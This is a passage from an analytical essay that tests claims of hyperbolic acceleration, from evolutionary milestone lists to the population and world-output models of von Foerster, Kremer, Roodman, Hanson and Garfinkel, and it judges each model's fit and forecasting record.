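Modis looked closely at the data and found a less smooth pattern than Kurzweil described, with seven bursts of acceleration separated by steadier periods. He placed the appearance of multicellular life at the centre of the second burst, which ran from about 1.45 to 0.82 billion years ago. The new date falls before that burst. For nearly 800 million years after the burst, while fish, dinosaurs and flowering plants appeared, he found that major events came at a fairly constant rate. He thought this was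 also true of the twentieth century.

Dates in human prehistory have shifted as well. In the 2002 list, *Homo sapiens* emerged 555,000 years ago and people domesticated fire 325,000 years ago. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) reverses the order, with fire 700,000 years ago and *Homo sapiens* 300,000 years ago.

### Can new combinations explain the curve?

A plausible mechanism would strengthen the case for real acceleration. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) proposes one, based on the idea that new things arise by combining old ones. Three elements allow seven selections: three single elements, three pairs and one set of three. Four elements allow 15. Each additional element roughly doubles the number of possibilities.

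Large combinations are harder to achieve, so Bellina and colleagues give a combination of $i$ elements a weight of $\alpha^i$, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. If $M$ is the number of elements so far, the growth equation is

$$\frac{dM}{dt} = \nu\sum_{i=1}^{M}\alpha^i\binom{M}{i} \approx \nu(1+\alpha)^M = \nu e^{\beta M}, \qquad \beta = \ln(1+\alpha).$$

Here $\binom{M}{i}$ is the number of ways to choose $i$ elements from $M$, and $\nu$ sets the time scale. The rate of new events, $\rho = dM/dt$, then obeys

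$$\frac{d\rho}{dt} = \beta\rho^2,$$

which is the equation for hyperbolic growth. The number of events doesn't itself follow a simple hyperbola. It grows with the logarithm of $1/(t^*-t)$, where $t^*$ is the date of the singularity.

Bellina and colleagues fitted $\alpha = 0.670$ to the Modis–Kurzweil list and $\alpha = 0.837$ to Panov's. They interpret $\alpha$ as the fraction of possible combinations that succeed, and treat the similar values as a sign of a similar process. But even spacing predicts these values without any combinations. In their fits, $\beta$ is the size of each gap as a fraction of the time remaining. For an evenly spaced list, in which each event is $f$ times more recent than the last, $\beta$ is $1 - 1/f$. This gives 0.56 for Modis's list and 0.63 for Panov's, where $f$ is about 2.7, close to the fitted values of 0.51 and 0.61. Including more events would make $f$,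 and therefore $\alpha$, smaller, so $\alpha$ mainly measures how detailed the list is.

It is also unclear how the model would apply to this list. Engineers combine existing parts to make new machines, but nobody can combine the Milky Way with the first flowering plants. Bellina and colleagues say they know of no specific mechanism behind these events, so they allow every combination. Their model shows how acceleration could arise, but it isn't evidence that acceleration happened.

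Bellina and colleagues are rightly sceptical about the singularity. Their fits date it to 2058, give or take 18 years, for the Modis–Kurzweil list and 2016, give or take 3, for Panov's. The results depend heavily on the last data point. The first fit also contains a dating error. Modis counted years before 2000, but they counted the same numbers back from 2020, which puts the internet milestone in 2015 instead of 1995. Correcting this moves the singularity date from 2058 to 2038.

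They also argue that the singularity comes from treating time as continuous. If the equation advances in fixed steps, such as one year, $M$ can grow explosively but remains finite after any number of steps. A real process with a minimum delay, such as the time needed to build and test an invention, would behave more like the fixed-step version.

Their forecasts, however, jump from each milestone to the next instead of using fixed steps, and predict milestones around 2045 and 2065. This method only postpones the singularity. Bellina and colleagues say it passes the singularity because 2065 is later than 2058, but each predicted gap is about two-thirds of the previous one, so the gaps have a finite sum and infinitely many milestones would still arrive by about 2103. Correcting the dating slip brings all three predicted dates forward by 20 years.

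The same paper's results on American patents are more informative, because patents are at least countable. The number of patents has grown roughly exponentially since about 1900. The number of technology codes, the labels that the patent office uses to classify inventions, grew roughly linearly until about 1980. Bellina and colleagues treat each patent as a combination of codes, and find that the number of patents rises exponentially with the number of codes:

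$$P \propto e^{\beta C},$$

where $P$ is the number of patents, $C$ is the number of codes and $\beta$ is about 0.0000418. Patents double with every 16,600 or so new codes. If codes arrive at a steady rate, patents therefore grow exponentially and there is no singularity.

Growth in the milestone model is faster than exponential because every new event immediately becomes an ingredient for further events, whereas in the patent model the supply of ingredients grows steadily however many patents there are. Progress that builds on combinations can therefore be exponential or hyperbolic, depending on how much each invention adds to the stock of useful parts. The number of patents is an imperfect measure, since a minor improvement carries the same weight as the transistor.

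### Why Modis rejects the singularity

Modis used his lists to argue against a singularity. In 2002 he fitted two curves to complexity per milestone. He called the first exponential, but it was exponential in the number of milestones rather than in years. On this curve, the gaps between future milestones were 13.4 years, then 6.3, 3.0 and 1.4, each a little under half the previous one. All the future gaps add up to less than 26 years, so this is another version of the hyperbola, with every future milestone arriving by about 2026. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), Modis pointed out that this pattern would put more milestones in 2025 alone than in the whole twentieth century.

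His second curve, a logistic, fitted somewhat better. It implied that the rate of change had peaked around 1990 and that the next three milestones would come in about 2038, 2083 and 2152. But Modis later wrote that the uncertainties were too great to take the fits seriously. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* likewise notes that the same data could be the first half of a logistic curve or the approach to a singularity. Modis also took the symmetry of his curve to mean that the Universe is about halfway through its life, which is far more than 28 milestones can support.

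Modis also tried to estimate how much growth remains before the S-curve reaches its ceiling. Kurzweil places the present near the "knee" of the exponential, where growth starts to look explosive. Using examples such as oil production and world population, Modis estimated in 2006 that a quantity at its knee has less than a hundredfold growth left, and in 2012 he reduced this to about fourteenfold at most. But he also shows that an exponential has no real knee, because the apparent knee moves when the vertical scale changes, so it can't be used as a reference point for finding the ceiling. Finite resources are a good reason to expect growth to slow eventually, but they don't show that it will slow this soon.

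In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2020) reported seeing none of the milestones that the exponential pattern had predicted for 2008, 2015 and 2018. The logistic curve predicted the next one around 2033. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) counted AI as a new milestone and expected the next around 2050. His 2026 list dates the AI milestone to 2023, 28 years after the internet. That gap is twice as long as the exponential pattern predicted, but ten years shorter than the logistic curve predicted.

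Korotayev's formula has done worse by Modis's count. Applied step by step from 1995, it predicts milestones in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026, but Modis counts only one since 1995. A supporter of the formula could count more, perhaps starting with the 2012 advances in neural networks. The test is weak because nobody agreed in advance on what would count as a milestone.

Korotayev doesn't expect a singularity either. He thinks a long acceleration gives way to a slowdown around 2029, and that the slowdown has already begun. Bellina and colleagues object that the formula can't predict a slowdown, because it contains no resource limit or other cause of one. Korotayev therefore needs separate evidence for a slowdown, and he cites slower growth in population, technology and the economy.

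### How to test for selective memory

Comparing histories written at different times would directly test whether the acceleration is real. A real hyperbola has a fixed singularity, so histories written in 1800, 1900 and 2000 should all yield roughly the same date. If selective memory is responsible for the pattern, each history should yield a date close to when it was written. Researchers could also check whether later histories drop or merge events that earlier ones listed separately.

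A second approach is to decide what counts as an event before looking at the dates. For example, archaeologists could count every new type of stone tool in well-dated layers and correct for the smaller number of old sites, much as Alroy and colleagues corrected fossil counts. If new types still appeared at an increasing rate, selective memory could not explain the acceleration. Forecasts would also be more useful if people agreed beforehand on what counts as a milestone and let someone else judge whether one had occurred.

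The best evidence would come from quantities that don't depend on a list of events. No such quantity covers everything from cells to computers in the same units, but several cover long periods of human history, including world population.

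## What curve has human population followed?

People are easier to count than milestones, because someone has to decide which milestones are important enough to include. But most figures for world population before modern censuses are estimates, and the oldest are little more than educated guesses. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois fitted a hyperbola to such estimates, and their curve goes to infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026.

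### The doomsday formula

Animal populations usually follow an S-curve. As fruit flies multiply in a milk bottle, they compete for food and each one adds less to further growth. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, argued that people differ from flies because they communicate. They can form coalitions against nature, and a larger coalition protects its members better, so each person adds more to growth as the total rises. If the percentage growth rate rises with $N^{1/k}$, where $N$ is population, the solution is

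$$N = \frac{K}{(t_0 - t)^k},$$

where $t_0$ is the date of the singularity.

They fitted this formula to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. The exponent $k$ was 0.990, very close to 1, the value that gives a simple hyperbola. $K$ was 179 billion and $t_0$ was 2026.87 ± 5.5 years. In this fit, population in any year is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until $t_0$, so it doubles each time half the remaining years pass.

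The decimal .87 corresponds to the middle of November, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says the exact day was a joke, since the margin of error was years wide. Von Foerster didn't expect the population to become infinite either. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that he used the equation to draw attention to accelerating growth. Von Foerster's 1960 paper proposed a "peoplo-stat", a population thermostat to hold the average family to just over two children. Rocha, who had discussed the paper with von Foerster, recalls in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* (2026) that he also wanted to show how hopeless it is to assume that the rules of growth never change.

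The date of a singularity is hard to estimate from early data. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They put their own margin of error at about ten years. The error shrank only from about a quarter of the time remaining to about a seventh.

Later population estimates make even these margins look optimistic. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, gives 170 million people for the year 1, whereas the 1960 formula gives about 95 million. On a plot of $1/N$, a straight line from Kremer's figure for the year 1 to a later figure can be extended until it reaches zero:

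| Last data point | Margin claimed in 1960, in years | Singularity from Kremer's figures |
|---|---|---|
| 800 (Charlemagne) | 300 | 3517 |
| 1600 (Elizabeth I) | 110 | 2325 |
| 1800 (Napoleon) | 30 | 2219 |
| 1960 | 10 | 2077 |

A line through two points is cruder than a fit to all the data, but the singularity moves earlier every time, which suggests that growth accelerated more than a single hyperbola allows.

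### More people, more ideas

The economist Kremer explained the feedback. An invention costs the same to make however many people use it, so a larger population, with more potential inventors, improves technology faster. Better technology then feeds more people. Following Malthus, Kremer assumed that population grows until income per person falls back to the level at which births and deaths balance.

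Let $p$ be population, $A$ the level of technology and $g$ the research productivity of each person. Land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less than the last, and output is $Ap^{\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ below 1. Income per person is then $Ap^{\alpha-1}$, which stays constant only if $A$ rises in proportion to $p^{1-\alpha}$. The hyperbola follows in two lines:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = gp, \qquad A \propto p^{1-\alpha},$$

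$$\frac{1}{p}\frac{dp}{dt} = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \frac{g}{1-\alpha}\,p.$$

In this model, the percentage growth rate is proportional to population, so growth is hyperbolic. Growth would be faster than exponential even if the feedback were much weaker. If each person's inventions added a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, the percentage growth rate would still rise with roughly the two-thirds power of population.

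Kremer first tested the model on world population from one million BC to 1990. Each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more growth a year, and the fitted line passed close to zero growth at zero population, as the model requires. Recent figures dominate this result, and the link is not statistically significant over some earlier periods. The Black Death and the Mongol conquests, for example, cut population when the model predicts growth. Kremer replies that average growth rates still rose over the long run. Growth was below 0.00073% a year before 10,000 BC, 0.037% from then until AD 1, and 0.073% from then until 1600.

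A rising trend can't show that population caused the acceleration, so he also compared regions that could not exchange ideas. When the ice age ended, around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded the land bridges between them. If all regions began with similar technology and population density, the largest should have advanced fastest.

| Region | Land area, in millions of km² | People per km² in about 1500 |
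|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018 to 0.074 |

Technology in 1500 followed the same order. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked the mainland's boomerangs and spear-throwers and had lost the ability to make bone tools. On the much smaller Flinders Island, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut it off. Kremer calculates that if population had no effect, the four inhabited regions would fall into this order by chance one time in 24, and all five, including Flinders Island, one time in 120.

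Those odds exclude luck but not other advantages of size, such as having more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate. The model's numbers fit less well than its ranking. When Kremer set $g/(1-\alpha)$ to match the Old World, the model gave the Americas less than a sixth of their estimated population density. The value that matched the Old World was also more than six times the one from his world data. The comparison is good evidence that small, isolated populations advance slowly, but it doesn't establish that population growth followed an exact hyperbola.

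### One hyperbola or several curves?

Yakovenko's re-analysis explains why the singularity in the table keeps moving. In the nearly exponential period before about 3000 BCE, population doubled roughly every 1,940 years. From then until about 1700 it grew faster than exponentially. Yakovenko describes both periods with one equation,

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = \frac{N}{T}\left(1 + \frac{N}{N_B}\right),$$

where $T$ is 2,800 years and $N_B$ is 390 million people. This is the logistic equation with its minus sign changed to a plus. While $N$ is far below $N_B$, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As $N$ rises past $N_B$, the second term takes over and growth approaches a hyperbola. No sudden change is therefore needed to explain the bend around 3000 BCE.

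Around 1693, however, the data leave this curve, whose singularity lay in 3130, for a much steeper one. The number of people added each year roughly quadrupled near the changeover, and population soon followed

$$N \approx \frac{263\text{ billion}}{2030 - t}.$$

If population had stayed on the older curve, there would be only about 800 million people now. On this analysis, the nearly pure hyperbola lasted about three centuries, from 1700 to 2000, rather than the two thousand years von Foerster and colleagues assumed. Kremer's statistics give some support for a break at 1800, which he found when he ended his data in 1960 but not in his full sample.

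Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. From 1700 to 2000, atmospheric carbon dioxide rose by about 17.7 parts per million for each additional billion people. This correlation is weak evidence for that cause, because farm yields, medical knowledge and many other things also rose steeply over the same centuries.

After 2000, growth fell below the hyperbola. To describe the bend, Yakovenko changed the formula to

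$$N \approx \frac{263\text{ billion}}{\sqrt{(2030 - t)^2 + 32^2}}.$$

The 32 has almost no effect long before 2030. In 2030 it is the only term left in the denominator, and population peaks at 8.23 billion. Population then falls as fast as it rose, to 5.82 billion in 2062. The fall mirrors the rise because the formula squares the time left until 2030 and does not include births, deaths or ages.

The predicted peak is already too low. Statistics Times (2025), using the United Nations' 2024 projections, gives a world population of 8.16 billion for 2024 and 8.23 billion for July 2025. Yakovenko fitted his curve to World Bank data, which are slightly lower, at 8.14 billion for 2024 (Trading Economics, *World*). If the World Bank's total grew by about 70 million a year, as the UN's did, it would have passed 8.23 billion around the end of 2025. By July 2026 the UN estimate was about 8.3 billion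 (dpa-AFX, *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*, 2026).

For population to peak in 2030, that growth would have to disappear within four years. The UN expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, according to Scoop's *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century* (2024). A Chinese news report, 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026), describes a much lower forecast by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and a co-author, but even that puts the peak in 2056, at 9.0 billion. Yakovenko says that a delay of a decade or two would be tiny on the scale of history. That is a fair defence of the curve's overall shape, but allowing for such a delay gives up most of the forecast's precision.

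### Why the curve broke

About 8.3 billion people were alive on 13 November 2026, last month. The next table compares the 1960 formula with population estimates. The 1990 estimate is Kremer's, the 2025 estimate is the UN's, and the rest are from the World Bank's *Population, Total for World*.

| Year | 1960 formula, in billions | Estimated population, in billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
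| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2022 | 42 | 8.0 |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 |

For three decades population was ahead of the formula. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists several follow-ups, including one from 1987 titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula began to lose accuracy only around 1993.

Growth stopped following the hyperbolic pattern much earlier. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate keeps rising, but the World Bank's figures imply a rate that stayed at about 2.1% a year from 1963 to 1971. The formula's rate was only about 1.5% in 1960 and did not reach 2.1% until about 1980. Actual population therefore stayed above the formula's total until the 1990s, and comparing only the totals would have revealed the change about twenty years late. By 2025 the actual growth rate was 0.84%, compared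 with about 72% under the formula.

The main cause was falling fertility. Cohen's explanation is that von Foerster didn't allow for people choosing to have fewer children. Women now have about one child fewer on average than in 1990, according to Space Daily's *We often assume humanity will keep multiplying* (2026). Space Daily's *More than two-thirds of the world's people* (2026) reports that about 68% of people live in countries with fewer than 2.1 births per woman, roughly the number that keeps a population steady without migration. World population is still growing partly because the large generations born earlier are now having children.

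In a fuller version of Kremer's model, hyperbolic population growth can cause its own end. Technology improves at an increasing rate, but there is a limit to how fast people can reproduce. Once population can't keep up, income per person rises. At low incomes this means more surviving children, but at higher incomes people have fewer, partly because parents with better wages give up more income when they spend time raising children. Population growth then slows without any shortage of food or land. Kremer published this after growth had already begun to slow, so the model explains the slowdown only after the fact. Fernández-Villaverde's study found that fertility is now also falling in poor countries and among less educated people, so income can't be the whole explanation.

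In this feedback, more people produced more ideas, and more ideas supported more people. The second effect failed because richer societies now use better technology to raise living standards instead of having more children. The hyperbola fitted centuries of data well because both effects had held throughout, but the fit could not be used to predict when either would stop.

Slower population growth is therefore not evidence that technology has slowed. In Kremer's model, technology can keep speeding up for some time after population growth begins to fall. Eventually a shrinking population would mean fewer inventors, unless AI took over enough of their work. Since the 1960s, world output has been a better measure of acceleration than population, because it rises with both population and income per person.

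## What curve has world output followed?

Good evidence on world output covers only the last century or two. For earlier periods, economists multiply estimated population by estimated income per person. Most people then lived near subsistence, so estimates of early output mostly reflect estimates of population.

The growth rates below come from a series in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020), compiled from other researchers' estimates and expressed in 1990 dollars.

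| Period | Average growth per year | Doubling time, in years |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | 0.039% | 1,780 |
| 1 to 1500 | 0.083% | 830 |
| 1500 to 1700 | 0.19% | 370 |
| 1700 to 1820 | 0.52% | 130 |
| 1820 to 1870 | 0.84% | 82 |
| 1870 to 1913 | 2.1% | 33 |
| 1913 to 1950 | 1.8% | 39 |
| 1950 to 2000 | 3.9% | 18 |
| 2000 to 2019 | 3.7% | 19 |

Researchers have interpreted this record in three competing ways. The economist Robin Hanson sees a few long periods of exponential growth, each much faster than the one before. David Roodman, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, fits a single hyperbola with random shocks. The researcher Ben Garfinkel thinks the evidence is at least as consistent with slow premodern growth followed by one industrial take-off.

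### Hanson's growth modes

A growth mode is a long period of roughly steady exponential growth, followed by a shift to a different rate. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) fits three modes to estimates of world output since two million BCE and places the growth of animal brains before them.

| Mode | Doubling time, in years | Times faster than the previous mode |
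|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million | |
| Foraging | 224,000 | 150 |
| Farming | 909 | 250 |
| Industry | 6.3 | 140 |

The brain figure combines two trends since the Cambrian explosion. The mass of the largest animal doubled about every 70 million years, and brain size relative to body size doubled about every 50 million. Hanson admits that brain size isn't economic output, but includes it because a human economy could not begin until a land animal had hands and a large enough brain.

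No economy in the table of growth rates doubles every 6.3 years. That figure describes where Hanson expected the industrial mode to end up, because he allowed one mode to replace another gradually. If $x$ is the older mode's contribution and $y$ the newer one's, total output is

$$\left(x^a + y^a\right)^{1/a}.$$

When $a$ is 1, the two contributions add up. A larger $a$ makes the change sharper, and an $a$ close to 0 makes it very slow. Hanson's estimate was 2.4 for the change from foraging to farming, two activities that competed for the same land and labour, but only 0.094 for the change to industry. He thought the low value plausible because better farming freed workers for factories, and factories made better farm tools. On this estimate, the industrial contribution would not overtake the farming one until 2020.

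Hanson then calculated that if a further mode sped up growth by the same factor as one of the three earlier shifts, output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. He used the economic modes to estimate its date in two ways. If each mode multiplies total output by a similar factor, the next was due in 1976 or 1996. If each mode's own contribution goes through a similar number of doublings, it is due in about 2067 or 2075.

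Three or four modes are far too few to support such a precise forecast. If the speed-up factors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the two economic transitions, from foraging to farming and from farming to industry, give a 95% range for the next doubling time of about an hour and a half to seven years. That range includes the possibility of no speed-up. Adding the earlier step from brain growth to foraging narrows it to between half a week and seven weeks. Most of the apparent precision therefore comes from comparing brain size with economic output, although nothing requires the two to grow at related rates.

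The forecast also depends on how the modes combine. Hanson tried a simpler model that adds four exponentials, and it fitted almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% compared with 1.7% for the more complex model. In the simpler model, the next doubling time could be anywhere from about 18 days to four years. A simple hyperbola had an average error of 10%, though it had fewer parameters. In the abstract of another version, Hanson wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time measured in days.

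The models have a mixed record at prediction. Using only data up to 1900, the four-exponential model predicted a 35-fold rise in output over the twentieth century, close to the 37-fold rise in Hanson's data. His preferred model predicted a 22-fold rise. Fitted to data up to 2000, the preferred model implies that output should have grown about 2.7-fold by 2019, but in Roodman's figures it doubled. Part of the gap comes from the data, because Hanson's source added growth to allow for better and more varied goods. A similar allowance after 2000 would raise the actual increase to about 2.3-fold, still less than the model implies.

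### Roodman's hyperbola with shocks

Roodman used one equation for the whole period instead of separate modes. If $Y$ is world output, then, written informally,

$$\frac{1}{Y}\frac{dY}{dt} = sY^B + \delta + \text{random shocks}.$$

The left side is the percentage growth rate. The term $sY^B$ is the growth that comes from reinvesting output in people, machines and knowledge, and $\delta$ accounts for steady losses as machines wear out and skills fade. The shocks stand for plagues, wars and lucky inventions, and each one affects all later output. In one simulated history, output takes off before 3000 BCE, and in others it hasn't taken off by 5000 CE.

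The curve is exponential if the exponent $B$ is 0 and hyperbolic if $B$ is above 0. Von Foerster's population formula has a $B$ of about 1. Roodman's preferred estimate of $B$ for output since 10,000 BCE is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At 0.55, leaving aside losses and shocks, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%, so the next doubling takes about two-thirds as long.

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), Roodman's essay on the same research, explains the feedback with an example. An economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it adds one unit to each input. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. If the economy reinvests the same share, each input gains four units in the next generation and rises from 2 to 6. Output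 is then $6 \times 6 = 36$. Output thus grows fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second.

Standard growth models avoid this result by assuming that technology and the workforce grow at fixed rates, however rich the economy becomes. Roodman finds this implausible for technology because richer societies spend more on research. His alternative has a similar problem with the workforce, because greater output no longer leads to faster population growth.

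To test his equation, Roodman fitted it to the data up to a given date and compared its predictions with the next observation. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the predictions made from data up to 1700, so only 5% of simulated histories produced more. The observations for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though each prediction took the earlier growth into account. Observations since 1960 have been low. If the model were right, high and low results would be scattered at random, not grouped by period. Roodman accepts that the model failed in both periods, since industrial growth was faster than earlier history implied and recent growth has been slower.

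When Roodman fitted the equation to the whole series, actual output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories. This is a less demanding test, because the same data had set the model's parameters. The fit was much worse when he started the series a million years ago, and about 98% of the simulated histories never took off. He prefers to start in 10,000 BCE, partly because the older figures are so uncertain and partly because language may have changed how ideas spread.

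The median date for the singularity is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. When Roodman used data only up to 2000, the median was 2031, so 19 more years of data moved the estimate 16 years later. On a smooth curve with $B$ at 0.55 and a singularity in 2047, output would have grown by about 6.5% in 2019, far above the 3.7% average since 2000.

Roodman doesn't expect infinite output, because inventions take time to spread and production uses up natural resources. In one simulation that included resources, output shot up and then collapsed. He takes the singularity as a sign that the world economy is unstable, and that growth could surge or reverse. This warning is reasonable but much less specific than a date for the singularity.

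### How reliable are the early figures?

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) questioned the data behind these curves. Roodman's population figures for 10,000 BCE to 1400 CE come from an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote of their early estimates: "we haven’t just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

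Estimates of output need further assumptions. Roodman set income per person at $400 a year until 10,000 BCE, the usual estimate of subsistence. From then until year 1, he assumed that income rose in step with population. He filled gaps in the medieval record the same way. As a result, his estimate of average income falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400, the century of the Black Death, although historians think that European incomes rose because fewer people were sharing the land.

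Hanson's figures come mainly from the economic historian Bradford DeLong, who used a different shortcut. DeLong measured how income and population growth were related from the early nineteenth century until about the Second World War, and applied the result to prehistory. Each extra percentage point of population growth added $1,165 to estimated income. Roodman doubts that a relationship measured while incomes were rising also holds for subsistence economies.

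In both series, early output speeds up only if population does, and the population figures can also have assumptions about growth built in. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who replied to Garfinkel, agreed that people who make such estimates often rely on their own models of population growth. A curve fitted to the estimates may therefore reflect those models rather than what happened.

Hanson's foraging mode, for example, relies on an estimate of about 10,000 people two million years ago. Growing from 10,000 to about 4 million people in 10,000 BCE takes 8.6 doublings, or one every 230,000 years, almost exactly the doubling time he reports. But the estimate of 10,000 comes from genetic evidence about the population from which modern humans descend, and other human populations may have been alive at the time.

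Hanson also used an estimate of half a million people around 750,000 BCE that appears to contain an arithmetic error. Roodman noticed that the area and population density in the original paper multiply to 9.65 million people. That is more than twice the usual estimate for 10,000 BCE, so with the corrected figure there would be no steady growth among foragers to measure. The density is a guess, so the corrected figure doesn't show that population fell.

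Uncertainty about year 1 matters even more for whether farming societies grew faster over time. In the table, growth roughly doubles after year 1, from 0.039% to 0.083% a year. But a widely used database gives an uncertainty of 75% either way for population at that date. If output in year 1 was 75% higher than Roodman's estimate, growth was almost the same before and after it, at 0.045% and 0.046% a year.

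Roodman tested how errors in the early data would affect his results by moving all the figures up or down together, with the largest changes to the oldest. $B$ stayed between 0.49 and 0.62, and the projected singularity date moved by no more than four years, so a general bias in the early estimates would not matter much. The test doesn't cover errors in one period relative to the next, which could create or hide acceleration before 1500.

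Garfinkel ran a similar analysis on population figures up to 1700. His range for the exponent was about −0.2 to 0.5, where 0 means exponential growth. Roodman replied that any exponent above 0 leads to a singularity, so rejecting Kremer's value of 1 doesn't refute hyperbolic growth in general. Roodman is right, and most of Garfinkel's range is above 0. But the range includes both exponential and hyperbolic growth, so it can't support either, and Garfinkel thinks the data are too poor for the result to mean much.

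### One industrial take-off

Garfinkel suggests instead that growth changed when production methods changed. Farmers increased output mainly by clearing land, spreading better crops and acquiring draught animals, while industrial societies have fossil fuels, mass education and organised research. Some countries today also grow far faster than others for reasons unrelated to their size, and a country's growth can surge once an obstacle such as bad government is gone. Premodern societies may have faced many such obstacles at once.

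He suspects that growth in each earlier era was irregular but stayed below a rough ceiling. Some of the growth after 1500 may also have come from the spread of potatoes and maize from the Americas to Europe, Asia and Africa, which allowed farmers to feed more people. One could count this as a result of technology, since it depended on ocean-going ships, but it could happen only once.

England has unusually good records of wages and population, and they support the idea of a long period without progress. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) estimates English productivity from 1250 to 1870, separating the effects of technology from those of plague, which raised wages by killing workers. It finds no productivity growth before 1600, then growth of about 2% a decade until 1800 and about 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860.

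Productivity did not grow for three and a half centuries, which fits a take-off better than a smoothly rising curve. But the take-off was slow, since growth began well before the steam engine and took two centuries to reach its faster rate. Bouscasse and colleagues also found that much of the faster output growth in the Industrial Revolution came from land becoming less important in production, not from faster productivity growth. A sharp rise in output therefore need not mean an equally sharp rise in the rate of invention.

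England was also a small part of the world economy, and a country can stagnate while technology advances elsewhere. The English figures make a smooth worldwide hyperbola less likely, but they can't rule one out. DeLong, who built one of the long output series, also treats industrialisation as the great break. In *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"* (2013), he agrees that a technological singularity has already happened and identifies it as the long nineteenth century.

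### The slowdown after 1950

The figures since 1950 are much more reliable, and they don't show hyperbolic growth. World output in 2019 was nearly 14 times its 1950 level. With Roodman's exponent of 0.55, that increase should have roughly quadrupled the growth rate. Instead, growth averaged 3.9% a year from 1950 to 2000 and 3.7% from 2000 to 2019. It was already 5.2% a year between 1950 and 1953, so even the early part of the period shows no steady acceleration. The last part of this series uses growth rates from the International Monetary Fund.

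World output grew by close to 4% a year for 69 years, which looks roughly exponential, but that steady rate combines opposite trends. Population growth halved between the late 1960s and 2019, while poorer countries such as China grew quickly by adopting methods that richer countries already used. This kind of growth slows as poorer countries catch up, so the steady rate may not last.

Alexander (2019), in *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled*, argued that the population slowdown ended the acceleration. He plotted how long world output took to double at different dates. The doubling time fell for thousands of years, on a path that would have reached zero in the early twenty-first century, but stopped falling around 1960. From then on, extra output mostly went into machines instead of supporting more people, and Alexander pointed out that a tractor can replace farm workers but can't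 invent anything.

His explanation is plausible, and it fits the timing of the fall in fertility. Davidson (2021) makes a similar argument in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* The feedback between people and ideas would explain why world output accelerated over 10,000 years, and the breakdown of that feedback would explain why income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for about 150 years.

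Alexander overstates how regular the earlier trend was. He says an economist in ancient Rome using modern methods would have predicted a singularity in the early twenty-first century. With Roodman's figures and exponent, a curve through 10,000 BCE and year 1 reaches its singularity around 1330, while one through year 1 and 1500 reaches it around 3010. Alexander also describes growth after 1960 as a constant 2% a year, which is too low for the world economy.

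Following Christiano, he suggests that total output stayed on its earlier trend through the Industrial Revolution, and that incomes rose because output began to grow faster than population could. Roodman's later test counts against an unbroken trend, because three observations in a row, from 1820 to 1913, were well above what earlier growth implied.

Alexander thought AI could restart the acceleration by turning money into researchers again. One reader replied that AI would probably make human researchers more productive before it did research itself. Alexander answered that a one-off gain of that kind would not be enough, because hyperbolic growth would resume only if spending more on AI kept producing more research.

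### Which account fits best?

Between 1500 and 1950, the world economy went from doubling every few centuries to doubling in less than 20 years. This change is too large to be explained by any plausible error in the data, and it is consistent with all three accounts. The accounts differ on how output grew before 1500 and how it should have grown after 1950.

Christiano prefers continuous acceleration because it needs fewer assumptions. Three separate exponentials have more adjustable numbers than one hyperbola, so they should fit better even if they are wrong. He also points out that the growth rate kept rising for centuries after 1500, which doesn't look like a clean switch between two steady rates. Garfinkel replies that there is no reason to expect one, because industry spread from country to country over several hundred years, and adding the countries' output together would smooth out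 the change.

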